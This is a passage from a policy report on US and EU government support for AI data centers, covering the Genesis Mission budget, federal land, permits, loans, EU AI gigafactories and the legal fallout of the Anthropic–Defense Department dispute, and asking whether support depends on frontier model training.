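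| Money | Amount | Who provides it | Who receives it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and credits pledged in October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and eight others | The consortium's researchers | Wilkinson |
| First call for research projects | $293 million | Department of Energy | Teams led mostly by universities and laboratories | Wilkinson; Department of Energy |
| Awards of October 2026 | $159 million | Department of Energy | 12 research teams | Department of Energy |
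| Commitments by about 15 agencies | More than $5 billion | Federal agencies | Not broken down | FedScoop |
| Proposed AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Congress | Genesis programs; both chambers refused | FedScoop |

### The fight over the budget

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum that would run the Genesis Mission. The office had no budget the year before, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

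Both chambers rejected that request, but not Genesis itself. The House committee supported the program but asked for more detail about its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). It also declined to move $4.7 billion of unspent infrastructure money to AI, quantum research and a new fund for power plants, according to the legislative news site Legis1. A draft the Senate committee released in November would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices, or 39% of the White House request.

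Congress had not settled the matter by late November. The department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Representative Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican whose subcommittee writes the House bill, said in October that he expected the bill to pass by that date, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. Another stopgap would probably leave the new office without money, because such laws normally fund only existing programs.

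Gil told FedScoop that Genesis was "limited by funding" and that it couldn't succeed on the intended scale without Congress. The outcome matters little to AI developers, though, because even the full $1.2 billion would pay for only about 3% of a 1 GW data center at Abilene's cost, and most of it would go to research.

#### Is Genesis taking money from other science?

Many scientists have more at stake, because the White House request would have cut the department's Office of Science, a major funder of research in the physical sciences, by 13% to $7.14 billion (Zhang 2026, American Institute of Physics, April). Total funding for the offices under Gil would have risen by $116 million to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. In effect, the White House proposed taking about $1.1 billion from existing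 science programs and spending $1.2 billion on the new AI and quantum office.

The largest cut would have been to biological and environmental research, from $854 million to $396 million, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Fusion would have lost about $50 million, even though Trump named it in the Genesis order. The House bill would reverse most of both cuts. It would also give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, an increase of $125 million, with more money for computing and Genesis, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

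Critics also say that Gil's office is already diverting research funds to Genesis. He disputed those reports in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He has also been asking Congress for more money, which would reduce the pressure on other programs.

Some evidence supports the critics. The proposed AI office had no budget in fiscal 2026, and the department made the October awards through its Office of Science, so at least some Genesis money came from the budget that also pays for its other research. Whether that amounts to diversion depends on what the money would have paid for otherwise. MIT physicists who use AI for calculations about fundamental particles are still doing particle physics, but a climate scientist who lost a grant because the department preferred AI projects would have a stronger case that money was diverted. Comparing grants by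 field before and after Genesis would help settle the question.

### Does Genesis reward scaling?

Trump's order begins with the "race for global technology dominance" in AI, so officials may well prefer partners that are moving quickly. But the order measures success by scientific results in areas such as critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors, so a small model that can predict how an enzyme folds could count for more than a large general model that can't.

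Scientific data may be the most valuable thing developers could get. The government has what the order calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets, and some of it isn't public. A developer that trained on these data could improve its models for chemistry or physics without using more chips. But the order doesn't give companies a general right to train on the data. It tells the Energy Secretary to write agreements on data use, model sharing and intellectual property, and to check outside partners before they get access. Classified, private and export-controlled data have further restrictions.

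Developers also get expert users. The department has roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, whose work includes problems that few ordinary customers would bring to a chatbot. If a model repeatedly made the same mistake in a reactor simulation, its developer could learn a lot from the experts who noticed. The developer would learn less if laboratories had to keep the details secret, as in nuclear weapons work.

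Government purchases are less certain. Trump's order does not commit the government to buying anything from the companies that take part. Free credits could still lead to sales, because a laboratory that builds its tools around one model may pay to keep using it when the credits run out. The department's architecture-agnostic approach would limit this advantage. Developers are also unlikely to own many of the discoveries. According to MeriTalk, research teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them. A company that only supplied a model might therefore get nothing from a successful drug or battery.

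Publicity is easier to get. The signing companies met Wright and Kratsios at the White House in December 2025, and the White House announced the October pledges. Such publicity might be especially useful to a developer in trouble with another part of the government. Anthropic, for example, was among the October donors despite its dispute with the Defense Department.

None of these benefits adds much to a developer's training capacity, and the credits use some of it. When scientists spend OpenAI's credits, its models run on chips that could otherwise serve paying customers or, in some cases, train new models. The amount is modest, since $200 million would cover about nine days of costs at a 1 GW data center, which Epoch AI estimates at $8.5 billion a year.

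The platform could be an exception, because the order requires it to support large-scale model training. The department intends that capacity for scientific models and approved users. An AI developer might use it to train a model of materials or proteins with a laboratory. Using it for the developer's next general model would be hard to justify, especially while universities were competing for the same machines.

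Membership doesn't depend on having a frontier model either. Twenty of the 24 organizations that signed in December 2025 were not frontier developers. The consortium had about 40 members in July 2026 and about 70 by November, far more than the number of companies that train frontier models worldwide. Meta was not in the first group, which suggests that joining is voluntary for frontier developers.

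A developer that stopped training could keep contributing for some time, because laboratory scientists need models that work now. A pause of a few months might make little difference to them. After two years, the developer's models could be well behind its rivals', and laboratories would have a practical reason to switch even if no official wanted to punish the company. Genesis therefore gives developers an indirect reason to keep improving their models, and training larger ones is one way to do that.

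The White House announced OpenAI's $200 million pledge only weeks after the company paused some of its training, so the pause evidently didn't disqualify OpenAI as a partner. This is weak evidence of the government's attitude toward the pause, however, because OpenAI was giving away credits and officials had little reason to refuse them.

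## Is support tied to leadership at the frontier?

No current form of US support for AI data centers requires anyone to train a frontier model. President Biden included such requirements in a January 2025 executive order, which President Trump revoked six months later. The remaining link is indirect. Frontier developers create much of the demand for the largest data centers, and officials choosing among projects may prefer the ones those developers want. There is good evidence of this demand, but little evidence that officials have this preference.

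### Biden's order on frontier data centers

In Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three federal sites for data centers, if possible, and to hold competitions for them. The winners would aim to have data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

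The sites were for "frontier AI data centers". These had to be capable of developing, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art at the time, in either performance or the computing power used to develop it.

This definition contains no number, so officials would have had to judge each case against a requirement that kept changing. Suppose a state-of-the-art training run needed 200 MW in 2025. If the requirement doubled every year, as Epoch AI reported it was doing, such a run would need 800 MW in 2027. A 300 MW site could have met the definition when its builder applied in 2025 but not when it opened in 2027, unless officials accepted a slower training run as reasonable.

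The definition covered a data center's capabilities, while other parts of the order dealt with its planned use. Bidders had to submit a plan for the frontier training they proposed to do at the site. The selection criteria included plans for "high-quality AI training operations" and the skills of the bidder's AI scientists. Both secretaries could drop these requirements, though, if they thought the requirements didn't serve national security or the public interest.

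Biden's order favored frontier training but not the companies that already led in it. A builder like Crusoe could have won a federal site by partnering with an AI developer that would do the training. The secretaries had to consult the Attorney General about competition and consider whether a bidder already had another federal site. At least one winner was supposed to be a group of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified group applied.

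The order also listed terms for the leases:

| Subject | What the lease should require |
|---|---|
| Power | Enough new clean generation to match the data center's use hour by hour |
| Costs | The lessee pays for the land at market value, environmental reviews, grid upgrades and decommissioning |
| Security | Federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which also protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
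| Model evaluation | An agreement with the Commerce Department on joint research and risk tests |
| Government use | Access to the models for national security work, on terms no worse than market rates |
| Spare computing | A plan to offer startups and small firms any computing not dedicated to frontier training or otherwise allocated |
| Chips | Developers buy a suitable share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify such chips for use |

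The clean power term in Biden's order was hard to meet because clean generation had to match the data center's use hour by hour. A 100 MW data center that runs around the clock uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. A solar farm could produce that much during the day, which would be enough under a rule that compared yearly totals, but under the order the lessee would still have needed batteries or another clean source at night.

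The evaluation agreements would have been with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, whose staff would have tested models that companies developed or ran at the site for national security risks. A developer that stopped training because it had found a serious danger would hardly have violated the spirit of these terms, since one of their purposes was to find dangers.

The lease terms in Biden's order listed no penalty for a lessee that stopped frontier training. The closest term covered spare computing. If a lessee paused training, its plan might have required it to offer startups and small firms the chips it no longer dedicated to that purpose. The chips would not have gone to a competing frontier developer.

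Biden's order linked the use of federal land to frontier training. Trump revoked it in a single sentence of his July 2025 order. All six federal sites that have a chosen partner got that partner after the revocation, so none went through Biden's competition. Trump's officials could have reused the link to frontier training, but they dropped it while still offering federal land. This is fairly strong evidence that they did not see frontier training as essential. It isn't conclusive, because they dropped the clean power and labor terms at the same time and may have cared much more about removing those.

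### Europe's AI gigafactories

Training frontier models is still part of the stated purpose of the European Union's largest computing program. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows public money for "AI gigafactories", which must be able to handle "very large AI models" from development to large-scale inference. The Council of the European Union expected the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful public AI centers have.

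The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, expressed this as a number of chips. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) use the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has the equivalent of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as the benchmark. Three to four times that is 72,000 to 96,000, and the specifications set the minimum at 75,000 for a medium-sized gigafactory and 100,000 for a large one.

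The EU's test is therefore also based on size, measured in processors instead of megawatts. The regulation's criteria for choosing among bidders include technical quality, energy efficiency, benefit to the European AI industry and financial viability, but not whether a bidder has trained a frontier model. The lead company must be under European control, so OpenAI and Google couldn't lead a bid however good their models were.

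Two other provisions come closer to rewarding frontier training. A gigafactory's public funders must approve in advance any "significant change" in its strategic purpose. An operator that wanted to stop training models and only run existing ones might need that approval, although large-scale inference is already part of a gigafactory's purpose. The rule would bind the operator but not developers that rent computing time there. The EU can also give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, choosing them through a competition. This support would go to developers for training, so a project that stopped training would have no use for it.

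Public money covers a minority of the cost. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, or buys computing time worth as much, and the participating countries at least match it. The private partners pay for the rest and for running the site. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays the news site Reporter, the public money covers the AI chips but not the buildings, network connections, staff or electricity. If the eligible equipment were 60% of a project's total cost, a 34% public share of the equipment cost would be about 20% of the total.

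ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the EU would pay at most €500 million for each of up to four medium-sized projects and €1 billion for each of up to three large ones. That adds up to €5 billion, of which only €1 billion is for the first phase. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that this €1 billion is the EU's only firm commitment, and that the rest depends on the next long-term budget.

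Companies have been slow to bid. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives the original deadline as November 12, 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October officials postponed it to December 3 after receiving no offers. Having no offers three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment. But the deadlines kept moving. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives medium-sized projects until February 4, 2027, so that governments can finish their budgets. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bidders for the large sites now have until December 30.

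The known bidders look much like the companies that got US federal land. The Spanish group includes the phone company Telefónica, the bank Santander, the construction company ACS and the software company Multiverse Computing, along with the Spanish and Catalan governments. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a Nordic and Baltic group of two telecoms companies, two AI cloud providers and a maker of power systems. It also lists Orange and Iliad as bidders, and Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone as possible ones. None of the bidders it names is among the best-known frontier developers, though TelecomTV pays most attention to phone companies.

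Some prospective bidders doubt that enough customers want to train models. Reporter's sources said that very few companies are willing to rent computing power for training, and industry experts put current demand at about 30% training and 70% inference. They also complained that the EU wants a gigafactory to split its computing equally between the two. If that secondhand account is right, the equal split would be the clearest requirement in either the American or the European programs that a publicly supported data center maintain training capacity. But it might discourage bidders, who would have to reserve half their chips for training, the smaller part of the market.

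Europe has written frontier training into its rules, but it may get data centers much smaller than American ones whose federal support doesn't depend on training. Seven gigafactories at the minimum size would together have the equivalent of 600,000 H100 chips, while Epoch AI projects the equivalent of 5.1 million at Stargate's New Mexico site alone by the end of 2028.

### Proposals to trade fast permits for security

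Several research groups have proposed a different bargain, in which the government speeds up construction of very large AI data centers in return for better security. The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* calls for regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW. The federal government would help finance new kinds of power plants and speed up permits, and leading AI and computing companies would commit to protecting their technology.

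The argument rests on competition between developers. Strong security is expensive and can slow research, so a company that invests in it alone may fall behind rivals that don't. If strong security cost a company $1 billion and getting power sooner was worth $2 billion to it, the company would accept the bargain, and its rivals would have the same reason to accept.

In *Compute in America*, Arnab Datta (2025) argued that permits are the main obstacle to clusters of this size, because opponents can delay a power project in court for years. His example is the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line, which took a decade to get approved. He suggested faster environmental reviews, faster Energy Department loans, and using the Defense Production Act to move data centers up the queue for gas turbines.

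These zones would tie support to the frontier more closely than current policy does. Their 5 GW minimum is 50 times the 100 MW threshold in Trump's July order, and a cluster that size would cost about $190 billion at Abilene's cost per gigawatt, so very few companies could fill a zone. Under the bargain, though, a developer would have to protect its technology, which it could do without training anything new. Security would matter just as much during a pause, because a thief could use a stolen model whether or not its developer was working on the next one.

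OpenAI's own version has a different condition, that some computing power be set aside for local use. It proposed "AI Economic Zones", where states would speed up permits for data centers, reactors, and wind and solar farms, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI Economic Zones for data center permitting*. A developer that had paused training could provide that computing power more easily than one that needed every chip.

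In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations has proposed a law that would make every EU country set up special compute zones with common, faster rules on data centers, energy and security, which it compares to the United Kingdom's AI Growth Zones. The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* argues that such zones give companies large tax breaks without making them accountable to residents, who rarely see the benefits. That objection applies better to state tax zones than to a federal program whose main benefits are permits and power, although residents could still object to losing a say in what companies build near them.

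Trump's July order includes the faster permits from these proposals but not the security commitments. The closest thing to those commitments is the Army's preference for data centers that can handle classified work, but it applies to bidders for military land and is not a condition of federal help in general.

### Criteria and recipients in the United States

The table sets the written criteria for each main form of support against the organizations that have received it.

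| Form of support | Written criterion | Actual recipients | Frontier model required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits under the July 2025 order | More than 100 MW of new load for AI, or a project that supplies such data centers and meets a test of spending, load, national security or designation | Project Sponsors, usually builders and suppliers | No |
| Planned federal loans and grants under the same order | Qualifying Project | None known | No |
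| Energy Department land | At three of the sites, ready technology, sound finances and a plan for permits | SB Energy affiliate, Brookfield, Amentum | No |
| Army land | At nine bases, a private power plant, backup supply and majority American ownership | Carlyle and CyrusOne, in earlier deals at other bases | No |
| Public land | An application that the Interior Department approves | Townsite Solar 2 | No |
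| Energy Department loans | Contribution to energy security and grid reliability | AEP Texas and Alliant Energy | No |
| Japanese trade-deal money | Selection by US officials | SB Energy, for the Ohio gas plant | No |
| Tax write-offs | Purchase of qualifying equipment | Any profitable owner of chips, such as Google or Meta | No |
| Genesis Mission agreements | Stated interest, or existing work with the Energy Department | 24 organizations at first, including four frontier developers | No |
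| Public endorsement by the president | None | OpenAI and other leading developers | Not in writing, but most have one |

Officials, by contrast, talk about these programs in terms of leadership and competition. The White House published a plan titled "Winning the AI Race" on the day Trump signed the July order, and building AI infrastructure is one of the plan's three main parts, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump promised "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", CIO Dive reported. David Sacks told reporters that the United States wanted to win a global competition. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order issued five months later, also begins by discussing American leadership.

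The goal of winning a race between countries can be consistent with the criteria used to choose between projects. An official who wants the United States to beat China may care about the total amount of American computing power, or about how many people and companies use American AI. A data center that only serves existing models adds to both. Such an official would have little reason to care which American developer is ahead, or whether one of them stops training while the others continue.

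Rules written in megawatts and dollars are also easier to administer, because an official can read both off an application and check them later. If the government required a state-of-the-art model, it would have to rank models and keep updating the ranking, as Biden's officials would have had to do. It would also have to decide how to treat a builder whose tenant slipped from first place to fourth.

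Officials have discretion over designations, civilian land and the Japanese money, and this is the only criterion that leaves room for them to favor developers at the frontier. They do not have to explain whether a developer's position at the frontier influenced their choice.

### The case that a tie exists anyway

Demand is one reason to think government support follows the frontier. The July order helps large AI data centers, and the largest exist because a handful of developers want them. The clearest example is the Ohio campus, which OpenAI leased partly for frontier training. Few other tenants could have justified a campus that large, so it would probably be far smaller if no American company were training frontier models.

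The Ohio project also has the most kinds of federal help, with land, permit scheduling and money from the trade deal with Japan. It is the only one of the six federal sites with a known frontier developer as a tenant. This is consistent with officials using their discretion to help the country's leading AI developers.

The president's attention goes to frontier developers. Six companies signed the voluntary safety accord at the White House on September 29: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Five of the six train frontier models, and none is a company like Crusoe or Brookfield. Regular access to the president could help a developer, or the owner of a data center it leases, when an official faces a close decision.

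But an accord on AI safety would naturally involve the companies that train the models, and the signing had nothing to do with awards for data centers. Dario Amodei also signed it. Basu calls him the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development, so calling for a slowdown evidently didn't exclude him. But his company was still training frontier models, and his example doesn't show how officials would treat a company that had stopped.

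The Ohio evidence is also limited because it comes from one site. SoftBank owns most of SB Energy and could raise enormous sums, and the money for the power plant came from Japan, SoftBank's home country. These facts could explain the federal help even if the government had no preference for OpenAI.

A preference for the frontier also wouldn't explain several decisions. At Paducah and Savannah River, the Energy Department chose partners that hadn't named an AI tenant. The July order treats inference and training alike, and officials dropped Biden's requirement for a training plan.

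### The case against a tie

One argument against a link between support and frontier leadership is that AI developers don't hold most of the awards. Infrastructure companies have all six federal sites, and power companies have the closed Energy Department loans. Universities and national laboratories lead most of the Genesis research projects. If the government were rewarding progress at the frontier, it would be odd to give almost all the awards to companies that have never trained a large model.

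This argument is weaker than it appears, because many forms of support can only go to an owner. A permit to fill a wetland goes to the builder, even if the future tenant is the reason for the project, and a loan for power lines goes to the utility that owns them. OpenAI rents most of its computing, so its name would rarely appear on an award even if officials wanted to help it. Google, Meta and xAI's parent company would be a better test because they own large data centers. If they got permits faster than equally large infrastructure companies did, that would suggest a preference, but agencies don't have to report the figures needed for the comparison.

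The case against a tie also doesn't explain why the support is for AI, or why Trump presented Stargate himself when no federal money was going into it. Under the July order, an AI data center that adds 150 MW of load qualifies automatically, while a steel mill that adds the same load gets nothing unless it supplies data centers. Officials clearly favor the AI industry, and they often justify this by citing a race that frontier developers are in.

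The company that holds an award isn't always the one that benefits most. Suppose faster permits let a landlord finish a 1 GW data center six months early. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $8.5 billion a year for such a site, the tenant could start using more than $4 billion worth of computing sooner. How the two companies share the gain depends on their bargaining power. A landlord with many interested tenants can charge higher rent for early delivery. An AI developer that leases several gigawatts at once and has landlords competing for its business can probably keep more of the gain. In Ohio, OpenAI is both the tenant and a part owner of the landlord, so it would benefit either way.

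## Could the government withdraw support from a developer that stops training?

The government could withdraw some support from a developer that stopped training, but it could rarely claim that stopping broke a rule. No current program requires frontier training, so officials would have to use general powers to revoke a lease, leave an agreement or stop buying the company's products. Several of these powers would affect an infrastructure company before the developer. In 2026 the Trump administration used its powers against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of the company's models, and the courts blocked some of the administration's actions and upheld others.

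### Leases on military land

The July 2025 order directs the Secretary of Defense to use section 2667, a law on leasing military land, for data centers on bases. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* limits these leases to five years and requires that the secretary in charge be able to revoke them at any time. The secretary can waive either rule after determining that a waiver would promote the national defense or serve the public interest.

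The Army is offering 25-year leases at nine bases, which means it has to waive the five-year limit for each of them. Waiving the right to revoke is a separate decision, so the Army could grant a 25-year lease and still be able to revoke it. Lenders would probably want both waivers before financing a power plant worth billions of dollars, because otherwise the borrower could lose its site at any time.

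If a lessee's AI tenant stopped training in the fourth year of a 25-year lease, the Army could end the lease without showing a breach, unless it had waived its right to revoke. According to National Law Review's summary, none of the main terms the Army has proposed depends on what a tenant computes, so switching from training to inference would not breach them.

A halt could still lead to a breach indirectly. If the tenant stopped both training and paying rent, the lessee might be unable to maintain the base's backup power. Section 2667 provides no compensation for a lessee that loses its lease. It only allows the lease to give the lessee a first right to buy the land if the government revokes the lease in order to sell.

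### Energy Department sites

The Energy Department leases land under other laws. It has not yet signed a lease with Amentum at Savannah River, so it could end the talks without accusing the company of a breach.

The lease would be phased, like the one at Portsmouth, so the department could make each new parcel depend on a milestone, such as finished financing or a working power plant. A tenant that stopped training wouldn't delay construction unless it also gave up its space.

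A clause on permitted uses could matter more. A developer that stopped training and ran only existing models would comply with a lease that allowed only an "AI data center", but it could breach one that required frontier training. NNSA describes the Savannah River project as an AI data center with its own power supply and doesn't mention frontier training, so the broader wording seems more likely. It has not announced the lease terms, though, and could still negotiate a narrower clause.

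### Permits and the July 2025 order

A president could easily end the faster permitting under Executive Order 14318 with a new order revoking it in one sentence, as Trump's order did to Biden's. A sponsor still waiting for a permit would then lose its priority, and would have no claim for the lost time because Executive Order 14318 creates no enforceable right.

Permits that agencies have already issued are more secure. They rest on laws such as the Clean Water Act, so revoking the order wouldn't cancel them. A wetlands permit normally limits how much land a builder may fill, and an air permit limits how much its turbines may emit. Neither limit has much to do with whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, so an agency would struggle to justify revoking a permit because a developer stopped training.

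The December 2026 permitting act gives fully approved projects some further protection, so an official who wanted to hurt one would probably look for a permit violation. Minor violations are common on large construction projects, and agencies have some choice about which ones to pursue.

### Loans and tax relief

A loan contract usually includes covenants, which are promises the borrower has to keep until it repays the debt. A common covenant sets a minimum for this ratio:

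coverage = (revenue − operating costs) / annual debt payments

Suppose a data center owner receives $500 million a year in rent and spends $150 million on operations. That leaves $350 million to cover $250 million in debt payments, a coverage ratio of 1.4. If the loan requires a ratio of at least 1.3, the owner complies even if its tenant stops training, as long as the tenant keeps paying rent.

If the tenant then negotiated a 10% cut in rent, revenue would fall to $450 million and coverage to 1.2. The lender could stop paying out the rest of the loan or demand early repayment, depending on the contract. This would give a federal lender leverage over the owner, but it would have the same leverage if the tenant had negotiated the cut because of weak sales.

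No federal loan to an AI data center is known, so withdrawing one is hypothetical. The Energy Department's finalized loans went to power companies, and a developer that stopped training would affect those borrowers only if it reduced their income. The department has more freedom to withdraw support from Constellation and Vistra, which have only conditional offers.

Tax relief is the hardest support for an official to withdraw. Congress set the federal write-off for equipment, and any business that meets its terms can claim it. Repealing it would take a new law and would affect every company that buys equipment, not just the one that stopped training. A state exemption can have continuing conditions, such as the 20 jobs Texas requires. A data center that switched from training to inference would probably keep those jobs, but one that closed might not.

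### Genesis agreements and endorsements

The Energy Department could easily leave a Genesis Mission memorandum of understanding, although halting training wouldn't make a developer ineligible under the department's published criteria. If the department left, the developer could lose access to laboratory scientists and some future projects, but not a data center.

The president's endorsement is not a legal commitment, so Trump could praise a developer one week and attack it the next, and the company couldn't sue to restore the endorsement.

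The table assumes that the developer stops training but continues to serve users and pay its bills.

| Support | Who holds it | Can the government end it? | Would a halt in training be a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military lease | Infrastructure company | Yes, at any time unless the secretary waives that right | No, on the terms the Army has proposed |
| Energy Department land at Savannah River | Amentum, as the chosen negotiator | Yes, by not signing | There is no lease to breach |
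| Energy Department lease at Portsmouth | SB Energy affiliate | Depends on the lease | Only if the lease requires training |
| Faster permits under the July 2025 order | Project Sponsor | Yes, by revoking the order | No |
| Permit already issued | Builder or owner | Only under the laws that govern the permit | No |
| Closed federal loan | Power companies so far | Only as the contract allows | No, unless lost income breaks a covenant |
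| Conditional loan offer | Power companies so far | Yes, if the borrower doesn't meet the conditions | No |
| Federal tax write-off | Owner of the equipment | Only if Congress changes the law | No |
| Texas sales tax exemption | Companies at a qualifying data center | Yes, if the project misses its investment or job targets | No, unless jobs fall too far |
| Genesis MOU | AI developers and other partners | Yes | No |
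| President's endorsement | AI developer | Yes, at any time | No |

### What the government cut in the Anthropic dispute

The dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use finished models, and Anthropic had not stopped training. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted access to Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

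On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Military Times' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems. He also barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with the company.

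Agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed Anthropic from its AI testing platform and a list of approved suppliers, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it.

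The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which later chose Amentum for Savannah River, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. It also sent stop-work orders to Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When Trump gave his order, the department's Idaho National Laboratory was testing Claude for coding, FedScoop reported.

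Anthropic also lost some private business. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The agency actions that the court listed affected purchases and use of Anthropic's products, not land, permits or power for a data center. But Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic could have limited the company's access to computing. Amazon, for example, rents computing to Anthropic and sells cloud services to the military. Under a literal reading of the ban, Amazon would have had to choose between the two customers.

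### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in California, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's directive and Hegseth's announcement. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) left the Defense Department free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27 and approved a permanent injunction.

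Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. A company claiming retaliation has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have responded the same way without the speech. Judge Lin found that it hadn't shown this, partly because Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and rhetoric in his announcement. She also noted that, the day after the formal designation, a defense official had told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

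She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process and that eight civilian agencies, including the Energy Department, had acted without legal authority. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was also unlawful. The law he cited lets the secretary keep a supplier out of certain sensitive military systems, but it doesn't let him order contractors to end unrelated business with that supplier.

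The Defense Department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation, although it expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court upheld the designation on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

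The judges split two to one. The majority relied on the wording of the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority therefore didn't require a hostile motive, while the dissenting judge would have. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the same events.

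Both rulings were still in force in late November. The Defense Department has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*), while the California injunction prevents agencies from carrying out Trump's wider directive. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case. The government opposed the request in November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

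### Would the same actions work against a developer that paused?

The government would probably have a weaker supply chain argument against a developer that stopped training than it had against Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, and the appeals court relied partly on the risk of future updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A developer that stopped training would produce fewer updates. If it also withdrew a model the military was already using, the government would have a better argument that the developer was an unreliable supplier.

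The stated reason for a cutoff would also matter. Suppose a chief executive announces a pause and warns that new models are too dangerous. If a cabinet secretary then canceled the company's contracts and publicly blamed its "scaremongering", the company could use Judge Lin's reasoning to argue that the secretary was punishing it for speaking. If the secretary instead wrote that the company's models had fallen behind, it would have a much harder case, because agencies are free to choose a better product.

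If the government passed over a data center company for a lease because its tenant, an AI developer, had paused training, the company would have its own difficulty challenging the decision, since the speech was the developer's. Officials also rarely have to explain why they chose one applicant over another, so the company might never learn the reason.

The dispute also shows that agencies can treat the same company very differently. Anthropic signed a Genesis MOU in December 2025, two months before Trump's directive. It signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026, four days after losing in the appeals court, and was among the companies that pledged tools and credits to the Genesis consortium in October. The California injunction may partly explain why Anthropic kept its place in Genesis, since it prevented the Energy Department from carrying out the directive. Anthropic's participation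 therefore doesn't rule out that a president could lawfully end a developer's cooperation with the department.

The government acted inconsistently outside Genesis too. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly began using it. In June, parts of the agency lost access to a newer version, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Commerce Department also had export controls on two Anthropic models and was preparing to lift them by July 1, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

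### Could the Defense Production Act force a developer to continue?

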